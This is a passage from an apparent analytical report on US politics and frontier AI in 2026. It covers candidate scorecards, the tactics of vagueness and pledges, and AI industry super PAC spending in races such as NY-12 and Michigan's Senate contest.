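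Challengers are harder to score than incumbents because many have never held an office in which they could vote on AI, so Penta had to rely partly on their campaign websites. A first-time candidate's score may therefore summarize only the candidate's own advertising.

### Old statements

An accurate score can be out of date by Election Day. Jeremy Merrill analyzed politicians' newsletters and social media posts about data centers for the Washington Post. According to a summary by FlowingData, a site about data visualization, Republicans had emphasized the benefits, but their messages turned negative at the beginning of 2026. Newsweek's *Republicans Turn on Data Centers After GOP Warns of Election Risk* (2026) reported that by August, Mike Rogers, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Michigan, was calling for a one-year statewide moratorium. A scorecard based on Republicans' 2025 statements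 would have misled voters about the candidates' positions in the 2026 campaign.

One remedy is to give recent evidence more weight. The *2024 Congressional Innovation Scorecard* (2024), which rates members of Congress on patents and other intellectual property, covers three Congresses but gives the current one the most weight. However, when recent evidence counts more, politicians can improve their scores by changing what they say just before an election. A voter who suspects that a candidate's new position won't last may learn more from an older vote. A scorecard that shows the date of each piece of evidence lets voters decide for themselves how much weight to give it.

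### Language models as scorers

Language models make it cheap to score every member. Roe estimated that repeating the whole study would cost about $300. Roe checked many of Claude's quotes and found few errors, although at least one quote had a minor mistake. A sample of GPT-4o's scores looked reasonable but noisy.

These checks can catch an invented quote but not an important statement that Claude failed to find. GPT-4o couldn't correct for such gaps, because it scored only what Claude had collected. The evidence for some members was also thin. Roe listed Representative Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican, partly because of a 2023 podcast with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Roe quoted Representative Eric Burlison of Missouri as saying that AI would probably be among the century's "most consequential technology transformations", which someone could believe without expecting AI to match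 human intelligence.

When a view is rare, even a small error rate can make a list of the politicians who hold it unreliable. Suppose 20 of 384 members with a record take AGI seriously. If a model identifies 90% of them, it finds 18. If it also wrongly flags 3% of the other 364, it adds about 11 names. The list then has 29 names, and 38% of them don't belong, even though the model classified nearly all 384 members correctly.

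Changes in political language can also cause mistakes. If a politician followed the Trump administration in calling all AI "super intelligence" and praised it for helping farmers, a model might count the remark as a statement about superintelligence.

Human review works best if the reviewer hasn't seen the model's answer. Amram had Claude grade everyone first, then checked nearly every senator and made a few changes. The small number of changes could mean that Claude graded well or that its grades influenced Amram's judgment. Amram checked the House less thoroughly, so the count of 120 House members with an A or B is less reliable than the count of 42 senators.

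Politicians' later actions provide another test. Two of the three co-chairs of the new House caucus, Nathaniel Moran and Don Beyer, were on Roe's January list, which included only 14 House members. So were Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who were pressing for a vote on their AI bill in September, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). But Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and Thune, who were negotiating a different Senate safety bill that month, were not. They may have become interested after January, or the models may have missed them.

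### Several issues on one scale

Politicians who disagree on most AI issues can get the same overall score on a single scale. Suppose a senator scores 1 on AI safety, 2 on regulation, 3 on jobs, 4 on data centers and 5 on national security on Newsweek's scale. She wants strict safety rules, but she also wants to build data centers and beat China. A colleague who scores 3 on every subject has the same average. A voter who cares about frontier AI needs the separate scores, and even the safety score may combine positions on testing frontier models with positions on protecting children from chatbots.

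Scales also differ in what they measure. OpenPolicy AI gives Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon 87% for alignment with principles such as transparency and accountability, while NOTUS uses one of his warnings about government power and privacy as an example of a critical statement. Both can be right, because a senator who distrusts AI may want more transparency and accountability.

Newsweek's label "booster" creates a similar problem. The magazine applied it to Representative Tom Kean Jr., whom the Center for AI Policy had endorsed in 2024. Kean could want both rapid AI development and the cybersecurity standards he had called for.

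The day after the election, Newsweek used its scores to argue that the lawmakers most in favor of accelerating AI adoption were the most likely to lose. It counted 13 boosters among the 15 House Republicans known to have lost, or 87%. But that figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. If that share was also 87%, boosters were no more likely to lose than other Republicans. Newsweek also reported that two of five defeated Republican senators were boosters but gave the share as 60% instead of 40%.

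### Chris Van Hollen's two ratings

Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, was not on Roe's January list of 21 members. In November Amram called him a strong A, quoting the senator's statement that "Frontier AI models pose risks for all of humanity today."

Roe and Amram used different criteria. Roe listed members who seemed to take AGI seriously, including some who worried only about China. Amram looked for statements that took catastrophic risk seriously, which a politician can make without mentioning AGI. This broader test may be one reason Amram gave 162 members of Congress an A or B.

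The ratings also drew on different evidence. Van Hollen's statement was a post on X, which Amram searched directly, whereas Claude's web searches for Roe may have missed such posts. Van Hollen may also have changed his emphasis in the ten months between the ratings. His team's reply to Axios in August cited a bill on data centers' energy costs, which suggests he was not yet eager to campaign on the dangers of frontier AI, though it doesn't show what he believed.

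Even if the A is right, it measures concern, not support for a particular law. Roe described Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, as concerned about safety, and Lieu has said that AI could "destroy the world, literally." But when he co-chaired the House task force, he told POLITICO that being scared of frontier models was not enough to justify legislation and that he wanted to know what specific harm a law would prevent (*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand*). Amram's website also tracks members' stated positions on four safety topics, which should be more useful than the letter grade to voters who want to know what a politician would do.

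## Why candidates stay vague and whether promises hold

A vague position on frontier AI does a candidate little harm with most voters, and it protects her if opinion changes or a rich opponent of regulation is looking for someone to attack. Parties that win power keep more of their promises than their reputation suggests. But a single member of Congress can't pass a law, so her most useful promises are about her own votes and bills.

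### What each answer costs

Suppose a reporter asks a House candidate whether she would vote to pause the development of frontier AI. If she says yes, she may win over voters and donors who want stricter rules, but she also gives industry-backed super PACs a reason to spend against her. (Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't coordinate with candidates.) If she says no, her opponent can quote her after the next AI accident. If she says "we need to get this right," people on both sides can hope she agrees with them.

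A candidate has more reason to stay vague when opinion is unsettled, because she may later want to change her mind. If a clear promise would add 1 point to her vote now and breaking it would lose her 4 points at the next election, she gains from making it only when the chance that she will have to break it is below 25%. For frontier AI, the gain may be well under a point, since few people vote on the issue, and the technology changes so fast that she could easily regret a promise within one term.

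### Testing vague candidates on voters

This reasoning would fail if voters punished candidates for being evasive. In theory, they could react either way. Suppose a voter wants a 7 on a scale from 1 (no AI rules) to 7 (a complete pause). One candidate is at 6, and a vaguer one could be anywhere from 5 to 7. On average, both are one point away from her. If she is cautious, she would choose the first candidate. If she likes to gamble, or assumes the vague candidate secretly agrees with her, she would choose the second.

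Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, tested this with 1,001 American adults in August 2007. Respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale, from a large increase in government services to a large decrease. They then chose between a candidate at one exact point and another whose position covered three points, for example one who wanted to increase services but didn't say by how much. Half the respondents saw the candidates labeled as a Democrat and a Republican, and the other half saw them labeled only with letters.

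Respondents later saw similar pairs, with the vague candidate replaced by a precise one at the middle of the range. If someone chose the vague candidate but not the precise replacement, vagueness had attracted them. With party labels, vagueness attracted respondents in 16 of 429 comparisons and repelled them in 7, a net gain of 2.1 percentage points. Without labels, the net gain was 0.8 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

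The vague candidate gained 5.3 points among members of her own party. They tended to guess that her position was closer to their own than the middle of her range was, while members of the other party didn't assume the worst about her. But that gain comes from only eight people who changed their choice, seven toward her and one away, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

When candidates had no party labels, people who were extremely sure of their position were about 9 points less likely to choose the vague candidate, though this result was just short of statistical significance. Few voters are likely to be that sure about frontier AI, so a candidate probably risks less by being vague about it than about abortion or taxes.

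In the experiment, no opponent attacked the vague candidate for dodging the question. Its vague candidates also ruled out more than half the scale, whereas a politician who says only "we need to get this right" rules out no position.

Real candidates may do worse. Simas's *Medicare for All, Some, or None?* studied Kamala Harris's unclear position on health care during the 2020 presidential race. It gave her little or no advantage over two leading rivals for the Democratic nomination, and among some respondents it hurt her against Elizabeth Warren. Health care was a major issue in that primary and her rivals had plans, so voters could easily notice what she left out. Vagueness about AI could likewise hurt candidates more if more of them publish plans.

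Vagueness may also appeal to people with strong views if the alternative is a known moderate. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Ambiguous Platforms and Correlated Preferences* (2022), vague platforms were more popular with voters away from the center when one candidate was known to be a centrist. A voter who wants a pause in AI development might similarly prefer a candidate who may support one over a candidate who certainly won't.

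### The 2028 Democrats and Sanders's pause

None of the likely Democratic presidential candidates Axios questioned in August 2026 endorsed Bernie Sanders's call to halt AI, but almost none criticized it, which left them free to support or oppose it later.

Candidates had recently seen how quickly opinion on data centers could change, and those who had said nothing in 2025 had no position to reverse. When Sanders became the first member of Congress to support a moratorium on data centers in late 2025, most Democrats whom reporters asked rejected the idea. By the following August, candidates in both parties were calling for state-level pauses. Representative Ro Khanna supported a construction pause in three states, which Axios described as a shift from his earlier stance, and some governors had turned against the kinds of projects they once welcomed.

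Candidates also take a risk by staying vague. Some Democratic strategists feared that the party would have no clear message on AI by 2028. The pollster Adam Carlson called Democrats "overly cautious" and imagined Vice President JD Vance supporting a data center moratorium before most of them did. Democrats who then backed one would look slow, and voters might doubt that they meant it.

### The cost of changing position

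How much a reversal hurts a politician depends on the position they move to. Doherty, Dowling and Miller tested this in two survey experiments in 2016, summarized in PoliSciData's *Changing Positions Can Hurt Politicians*. Individual voters preferred a politician who moved toward their view to one who kept a position they disliked. Across the whole electorate, however, changing position could lose a politician support unless a supermajority already favored the new position, though the damage faded with time.

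Large majorities favor AI safety rules in polls, so a senator who once opposed AI testing could probably start supporting it with little political risk. Promising mandatory testing and then abandoning it would be riskier. The risk of changing position on a pause in AI development is harder to judge, because opinion on a pause could still split by party.

Voters also seem to reward consistency for its own sake. *Candidate Repositioning, Valence, and a Backfire Effect from Criticism* (Gooch, 2022) reports an experiment with 2,694 respondents. Politicians who kept their campaign position on asylum seekers after taking office gained in favorability and perceived competence, while those who switched lost on both.

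Politicians may still lose more support by breaking a promise than they gain by keeping it. *Asymmetric Accountability* reports two online experiments, with 13,000 and 10,000 respondents, that used a government's real election pledges. Broken pledges often affected people's opinion of the government more than kept ones did. Keeping a pledge could even reduce support overall, because it put off the government's opponents more than it pleased its supporters. A cautious politician could therefore decide to promise as little as possible.

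Fear of reversing can also keep politicians from changing a position after the facts have changed. According to The Stanford Review's *A Guide to Flip-Flopping*, Van Houweling thought that Republicans who had publicly rejected health care reform would find it hard to compromise because voters would punish them for inconsistency. A senator who promised in 2026 never to support a pause could face the same problem after a serious loss of control over an AI system.

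### Signed pledges

Some groups use this fear deliberately. Americans for Tax Reform, founded by Grover Norquist, asks candidates to sign a promise to "oppose any and all efforts to increase the marginal income tax rates". In 2011, 236 House members had signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Take the no-pledge pledge* (2011). 41 of the 47 Republican senators had also signed, according to WBUR's *If You Take A 'Pledge,' Voters Say, Don't Take It Back* (2012).

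Tomz and Van Houweling tested this pledge in *Political Pledges as Credible Commitments* (discussed in The American Prospect, 2012). They described anonymous senators to survey respondents and compared how much supporting higher taxes hurt those who had signed the pledge and those who hadn't. They made breaking the pledge easier to excuse by pairing the new taxes with spending cuts and using the money to reduce the deficit. Supporting higher taxes still hurt signers significantly more than non-signers. Tomz and Van Houweling concluded that signers would "almost never find it electorally optimal" to break the pledge.

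Even voters who disagreed with the pledge punished senators for breaking it. Few people choose candidates based on frontier AI, but a voter with no opinion on testing AI models may still dislike a senator who broke a promise she signed. An opponent could therefore attack her for dishonesty without first persuading anyone to care about AI.

But the respondents knew little about these senators beyond the pledge. The journalist Ezra Klein objected that real voters know much more about their incumbents, and that a senator with strong ties to her constituents might survive breaking the pledge. Respondents were also told of the breach, which real voters might never hear about. The tax pledge works partly because a vote to raise tax rates is easy to recognize, unlike a breach of the AI Pact's looser promise to advocate safety reviews.

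An effective pledge can also stop politicians from doing what the public wants. WBUR noted that seven in ten Americans favored a minimum tax rate of 30% on millionaires in 2012, but only one Republican senator voted for it. The senators had reasons besides a pledge, including that the tax would cost jobs and could never pass the House. A pledge to oppose every override of state AI laws could have a similar effect, because signers would have to reject a federal bill with strict testing rules if it overrode weaker state rules.

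### How often parties keep their promises

The largest comparison of election promises suggests that many are kept. Royed, Thomson and colleagues (2017) examined more than 20,000 pledges from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries, using the same definitions throughout. Many parties that entered government were highly likely to fulfill their pledges, and significantly more likely than parties that stayed out. Such a study can include only pledges specific enough to check, so it can't show what happens to vague ones.

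Parties in government keep more promises than opposition parties because they run the ministries, draft the budget and usually decide which bills the legislature votes on. An opposition party gets what it promised only if the government wants the same thing or needs the party's votes. Even in government, a party in a coalition has to give up some promises to keep its partners.

Some promises fail because they depend on things no government controls. *Promises Made, Promises Kept?* (Thomson and Schneider, 2026) mentions a British prime minister who promised to cut net migration to the "tens of thousands" but could not overcome EU rules, employers' demand for workers and global shocks. A candidate's promise that nobody will ever build superintelligence has the same problem, because companies in other countries could build it whatever Congress does.

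An American legislator has much less control over whether a promised law passes than a governing party in Europe does, because she can promise only her own vote. Suppose nine in ten senators who promise a testing law vote for it, but the law has a one-in-five chance of passing. A voter who judges them by whether the law exists would usually conclude that all had broken their promise, when only one in ten had.

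The Democrats who won in 2026 could likewise keep every promise about their own votes and still not enact an AI law, because Trump can veto any bill Congress passes.

### Mallory McMorrow in Michigan

Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, chose to be clearer about AI than the 2028 Democrats. In February 2026 she was leading polls in the Democratic primary for the US Senate, according to Axios' *Senate candidate Mallory McMorrow has a plan for kids' online safety* (2026), which covers her plan on children's privacy and AI. In late May she released two more plans, on jobs and on AI safety, and proposed requiring frontier models to pass an independent safety review before release.

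McMorrow said voters had asked her about AI throughout the campaign, according to Transformer's *Do voters care about existential AI risks?* In a county Trump had won by more than 24 points, a Presbyterian minister told McMorrow that AI was among her greatest concerns. McMorrow had also met AI workers and researchers, some from frontier companies, who described existential risks as well as dangers to jobs. Her campaign received donations from Anthropic employees, so a clear position on AI can attract donors as well as repel them.

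Mallory McMorrow's rivals had also left her room to stand out on AI. Abdul El-Sayed, a progressive, concentrated on data centers, while Representative Haley Stevens mostly avoided AI while campaigning and promoted its adoption in Congress, according to NOTUS's *AI Is Scaring American Workers. Mallory McMorrow Sees An Opportunity*. McMorrow rejected a moratorium on AI as "wholly irresponsible", so voters who wanted a pause also knew where she stood. She expected the industry super PAC Leading the Future to attack her, though it had not entered the race when Transformer interviewed her.

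McMorrow had already lost her lead when she released the safety plan. A poll from May 1 to 7 put El-Sayed at 28%, Stevens at 18% and McMorrow at 17% (Michigan News Source, 2026). She suspended her campaign on July 5. McCaskill (2026), in *Michigan Democrat drops out of US Senate primary*, described her as a distant third in recent polls. An unnamed person quoted in ABC News' *Democrat Mallory McMorrow suspends her Michigan Senate campaign* (2026) said outside spending in support of Stevens was the biggest factor in McMorrow's decision. The story singled out the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a pro-Israel group, not the AI industry.

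McMorrow left the race, but Abdul El-Sayed supported the same idea. In June, his campaign's *First, Do No Harm* (2026) called for an agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, to evaluate frontier models before deployment. El-Sayed may have been responding to McMorrow, or may have been planning this anyway. He then beat Stevens by 48.49% to 47.51%, with more than 98% of the expected vote counted, according to Smart Politics (2026). He won the seat in November, as the Associated Press' *Abdul El-Sayed defeats Mike Rogers in Michigan U.S. Senate race* (2026) reported.

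Michigan elected El-Sayed to the Senate after he promised testing of AI before release, but the race is weak evidence that voters rewarded him for the promise. He was ahead before he published the plan, and McMorrow's similar proposal did not revive her campaign.

### What makes an AI promise checkable

McMorrow's promise rules out more than most. In *The Senate Is Sleepwalking into AI Disaster*, she wrote that companies should not be allowed to certify their own models, so voting for a law that relied on self-certification would contradict what she wrote. But she didn't name a bill, define "frontier model" or set a date. She could have served a six-year Senate term without introducing a testing bill and said she was still working on it.

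When a candidate names a bill or law, voters have a text to compare with the candidate's later votes. El-Sayed's plan supported Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would put half the equity of the largest AI companies under public ownership. In *Scott Wiener's Tech Platform* (2026), Wiener's campaign said that federal transparency rules must build on SB 53, a California law he wrote as a state senator. A voter can read SB 53 and check whether a federal bill requires more or less.

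Voters can also check a promise more easily if it says when a rule would apply. Saikat Chakrabarti's campaign promised in *Build an Economy for All* that companies would need a license before training a frontier model, not just before releasing it. If Chakrabarti had won a House seat and voted for a law that required review only before release, voters could have seen that he had settled for less.

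A threshold settles which models or projects a promise covers, and a date stops a politician from putting it off forever. Here is one promise in three versions:

- Vague: "I will fight to make sure powerful AI is safe."
- Checkable: "By June 30, 2027, I will sponsor a bill that requires independent testing before release for every model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. I will vote against any bill that overrides state AI laws without this requirement."
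- Conditional: "If the federal government's AI testers report that a model can design and train a more capable successor without human help, I will vote to stop companies from building such successors until independent testers have approved their safety plans."

The second version promises only things a senator can do herself. Even if party leaders never allow a vote, anyone can check on July 1 whether she sponsored the bill.

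### What each version loses as AI changes

A senator who makes a vague promise about AI can adapt to whatever happens without breaking it, because the promise rules nothing out. But voters can't tell whether the senator adapted after learning something new or gave in to a donor.

The checkable promise can go out of date. Suppose the computing power needed to build a model with a given ability halves each year. A dangerous model that took 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train in 2026 would take 0.5 × 10²⁶ in 2029, and the testing requirement would no longer cover it. A senator elected in 2026 would still have more than three years left in her term. She could keep her promise exactly as worded while the most worrying new models were exempt from testing. She could instead promise to let experts update the computing threshold, but then voters would have to trust the experts' choice.

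Named bills expire even sooner, because any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 dies and its supporters have to introduce it again. So El-Sayed will never vote on the version of Sanders's bill that he supported in June. Voters can check whether he sponsors a new version, but they will also have to check whether its terms have changed.

The conditional promise handles uncertainty better because the senator doesn't have to predict when a dangerous ability will appear. It also lets a candidate who opposes a pause today say what would change her mind, so she can later support one without reversing herself. The data center moratorium bill by Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez is also conditional. It applies only to data centers above certain electricity loads, and Congress could lift it by passing laws in three areas, according to ArcaMax.

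However, someone has to test whether a model meets the condition. A company might keep a model for internal use and never submit it, or the testers might disagree about what counts as "without human help". By the time they agreed, the model might already have built its successor. If no model meets the condition during her term, voters won't learn whether she would have kept her word.

A conditional promise should also say what would end the restriction. A candidate who says what safety plan companies would have to produce has at least begun to answer Rahm Emanuel's question about what should follow a pause.

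## Campaign spending by the AI industry and its opponents

Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026). Nearly all the candidates they supported in primaries won, but most of their spending in competitive general elections supported candidates who lost. Neither result shows that the spending changed who won, though it may have had more influence on what politicians were willing to say about AI.

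### How money can change positions

The simplest use of campaign money is to elect people who already agree with the donors. Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that AI groups wanted to "elect kindred spirits" rather than persuade opponents. This works best in an open seat that is safe for one party, because whoever wins the primary will almost certainly go to Congress, and a few hundred thousand dollars can pay for a large share of the advertising. But a new member has little say over which bills come to a vote.

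Donors can also frighten officeholders they never attack. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice told The Texas Tribune that policymakers "may be afraid of making them angry" because an industry that spent heavily on one election will presumably do so again. In *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists*, Wilkins quotes one person as saying, "In a lot of cases it is going to be easier to say nothing."

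Suppose a super PAC can afford five attacks of $8 million each, and 50 members of Congress would like to sponsor a law on testing frontier models. If only five sponsor it, each can expect an attack. If all 50 do, each has a one-in-ten chance of being attacked. Politicians therefore have the most to fear when few others have taken a position. That is also when the threat's effect is hardest to measure, because if it deters all 50, the super PAC spends nothing and nobody outside Congress learns that the threat worked.

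Finally, campaign spending can make an issue more visible. Voters may learn that a little-known candidate supports AI rules only because opponents spent millions attacking her for it. The attacks also give reporters a story about the industry trying to stop her.

### The groups and their donors

Leading the Future, the largest network, launched in August 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million that year, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave the same amount (Wright, *How allies of AI are ramping up their political donations*). By April 2026, Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Its super PACs include Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Its nonprofit, Build American AI, had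 about $50 million in cash when it announced a campaign for data centers in August (Axios, *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, 2026).

The network wants light regulation and one set of national AI rules that overrides state laws. Most of its money went to congressional races, but it also funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida (Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026)).

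Meta concentrated on the states. CNN reported that it launched a super PAC, American Technology Excellence Project, partly to counter state regulation of AI. A Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on Texas's state primaries, including races for the legislature. ABC News (2026) reported that Innovation Council Action, another industry group, which has ties to two of Trump's advisers, announced plans to spend at least $100 million.

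Public First Action, the nonprofit whose candidate questionnaire asked about whistleblowers and national security, leads the other side. Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, run it. It has three allied super PACs, Public First, the Democratic-leaning Jobs and Democracy, and the Republican Defending Our Values. It wants states to keep their power to regulate AI and companies building advanced AI to tell the authorities about their work in advance. By the end of June, it said it had raised more than $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)).

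The two sides disagree less than their ads suggest. Carson told CNBC (*What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*, 2026) that it would be natural to preempt state laws if Congress passed a comprehensive law. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, denied that the group opposed state laws and pointed out that it supported New York's. Voters therefore learn little from a candidate's backers about how she would vote on a particular bill.

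### Anthropic's restricted donations

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 but restricted the gift to public education and policy work. Many news organizations assumed the money would pay for election ads. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action disclosed the restriction until reporters asked whether the donation complied with campaign finance law, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July and said that neither donation could be used to influence any candidate's election (Anthropic, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the Public First network, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

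Transformer said the confusion had probably helped Public First, because politicians who believed that Anthropic would pay for ads had less reason to fear Leading the Future. If so, the money affected politicians' electoral calculations even though nobody could spend it on elections.

The restriction also limits election spending less than it appears to. A nonprofit of this type can't make political activity its main purpose, which lawyers usually interpret to mean that political activity must be less than half its spending. Each dollar of Anthropic's money that Public First Action spends on education therefore lets it spend almost a dollar from other donors on elections. Education can also look much like campaigning. One of the group's ads said that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and told viewers to call him and urge him to support AI safeguards.

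### What the ads talked about

Most of the AI groups' ads in Texas didn't mention AI. American Mission spent about $747,000 supporting Chris Gober, an Austin lawyer who won the Republican nomination for an open House seat. The Texas Tribune reported that the group paid for almost half of the advertising on his behalf. One of its ads called Gober a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to "defeat China". American Mission also spent about $511,000 on Jessica Steinmann, who also won. One of its ads praised her support for "American innovation" and the police.

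These ads may have helped elect allies, but they can't have given Gober or Steinmann a mandate for light regulation, because viewers didn't learn that AI policy was at stake. A voter who wanted frontier models tested could have chosen Gober for being tough on China, then found that she had helped elect someone she would have opposed over AI policy.

Public First's ads dealt with AI more often, though not always with frontier AI. Axios reported that its first ads included one for Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wanted to keep AI chips away from foreign adversaries. The group's Republican affiliate spent about $234,000 on Alexandra Mealer, a House candidate in Texas who wanted uniform national rules and promised to help turn Trump's AI framework into law. That framework asked Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens", whereas one of Public First Action's stated priorities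 was protecting states' authority.

### Alex Bores and Micah Lasher

The largest fight was over New York's 12th congressional district, a safe Democratic seat in Manhattan. Eight Democrats ran in the June 23 primary to replace Representative Jerry Nadler, who was retiring. One of them, state assembly member Alex Bores, had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. CNBC reported that Leading the Future opposed him largely because he had pushed for a stricter version than the one Governor Kathy Hochul signed, which the group supported.

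Bores had worked for Palantir, a data company whose software US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses. One attack ad from a Leading the Future affiliate said, "ICE is powered by Bores' tech." Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of Leading the Future's backers. Bores said he had left Palantir over its ICE contract and accused the group of hypocrisy. The ad attacked him on immigration, which many Democratic primary voters cared about, rather than on the AI law that had made him a target.

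Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Three other AI-focused committees spent nearly $19 million supporting him, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Most of that came from Public First's network, and a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen also contributed. No AI super PAC supported Micah Lasher, another assembly member, but former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting him. Campbell and Wuthmann (2026) reported in *Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic primary for Manhattan U.S. House seat* that outside groups spent more than $39 million in all.

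Lasher won with 39% to Bores's 35%, with 98% of scanners reporting. Jack Schlossberg got 11%, Nina Schwalbe 7% and George Conway 6%, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take cues from either of them on protecting children.

Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centers (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). Voters who cared about AI safety could have chosen either man without giving up much. Even if the industry's $8 million did defeat Lasher's opponent, the result was a congressman with similar views.

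Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. But Bores was little known at first and later had $19 million of advertising supporting him, so some of his rise would probably have happened without the attacks. Calvin also noted that Leading the Future had not celebrated the defeat. Asked about this, Vlasto said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

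Bores said the race showed that AI had moved from "a minor or latent issue" to the forefront of politics. That may be true in his district, but the attacks, the endorsements and Lasher's record all affected the vote, and nobody can tell from the result how many people voted based on AI. City & State listed OpenAI among the night's winners.

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, saw the money as a signal to other politicians (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). He said Leading the Future was warning that anyone who led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input would become a target, while Public First was promising to support such a politician. He thought Public First had failed too, because it wanted to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

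The race offers mixed evidence about the political risk of sponsoring a strict AI law. Bores drew $8 million in attacks but more than twice as much in support, and he nearly won a seat in Congress. Lasher supported the same law, but the AI industry did not attack him, perhaps because he had not led the effort. A cautious legislator might therefore decide to vote for such laws but not sponsor them.

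At least one target, Republican Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, was not deterred. He refused to drop an AI transparency bill despite pressure from the White House. He attacked AI super PACs while campaigning for the state Senate, won in June, and said he would continue to work on AI policy.

### Jesse Jackson Jr. and Val Hoyle

AI and crypto groups together spent nearly $20 million on Illinois's Democratic primaries and mostly lost, according to *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* (Brown, 2026). Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman, lost the Democratic primary for a House seat in March, even though Leading the Future spent $1.43 million on ads for him. Paul Kendrick, a candidate for the state legislature, said he did not want help from Making Our Tomorrow, a committee funded by Meta.

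Leading the Future had more success in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones (Axios, *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky*, 2026). Democratic voters may dislike AI industry money more than Republican voters do, or the group may have picked stronger candidates in the Republican races.

The case of Representative Val Hoyle, an Oregon Democrat, shows how a super PAC's support can affect what a politician says. Hoyle had called a White House attempt to preempt state AI laws "outrageous" and a "Big Tech backroom deal". In spring 2026, Leading the Future endorsed her, and Think Big spent more than $290,000 on ads for her. When a reporter asked about the support, Hoyle said that AI "must be regulated so that it does not harm labor or people", and her spokesperson said she hadn't sought the endorsement.

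Shortly after the reporter asked Leading the Future for comment, Hoyle's office sent a different statement, then revised it several times. In the last version, Hoyle said Leading the Future was building "a broader coalition around AI regulation" and that she couldn't "ignore the industry". Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future* also reported that she had filled out a questionnaire from Build American AI before the endorsement.

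Hoyle became friendlier to the group without clearly changing her policy. She called for federal rules but didn't say whether they should override state laws. There is no evidence that Leading the Future threatened her, and she was already the strong favorite in her primary. But she went from distancing herself from the industry's money to defending it, as a politician who feared losing that support might. When Congress next votes on preemption, voters can check whether this shift affected her policy.

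Support from Public First also caused trouble for candidates. Some voters saw its funding as AI money, even though it came from people who want strict AI rules. An opponent attacked Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina for accepting the group's help, although Foushee won, and Saikat Chakrabarti used the group's support for Scott Wiener against him in their race for a House seat in San Francisco.

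### The November results

After the primaries, the AI groups mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections, while the two main networks had put $50.7 million into primaries. Campaign finance observers told Sledge that the groups had realized how unpopular AI had become, partly because of anger over data centers.

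Their highest spending on a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future's super PACs supported the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Stan put the spending at $4.8 million. Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' political money, put it at nearly $4.1 million in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

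White's headline figures combine AI with cryptocurrency. In the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election, the two industries spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. But crypto groups spent more than $64 million on one loss, the Ohio Senate race. AI groups spent money in nine of the 12 races:

| Race | Candidate helped | AI money, by White's count | Result |
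|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future, nearly $4.1 million | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Mike Rogers (R) | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd district | Rhett Marques (R) | Public First, $960,000 in the primary | Lost |
| Maine Senate | Susan Collins (R) | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st district | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future, $509,000 in the primary | Lost |
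| North Carolina 1st district | Don Davis (D) | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against Buckhout | Won |
| Iowa Senate | Ashley Hinson (R) | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | Roger Marshall (R) | AI groups, $81,000 | Lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First, $263,000 in the primary | Won |
| Colorado 8th district | Manny Rutinel (D) | Public First, $600,000 against his opponent; Larsen's super PAC, $977,000 in the primary | Won |

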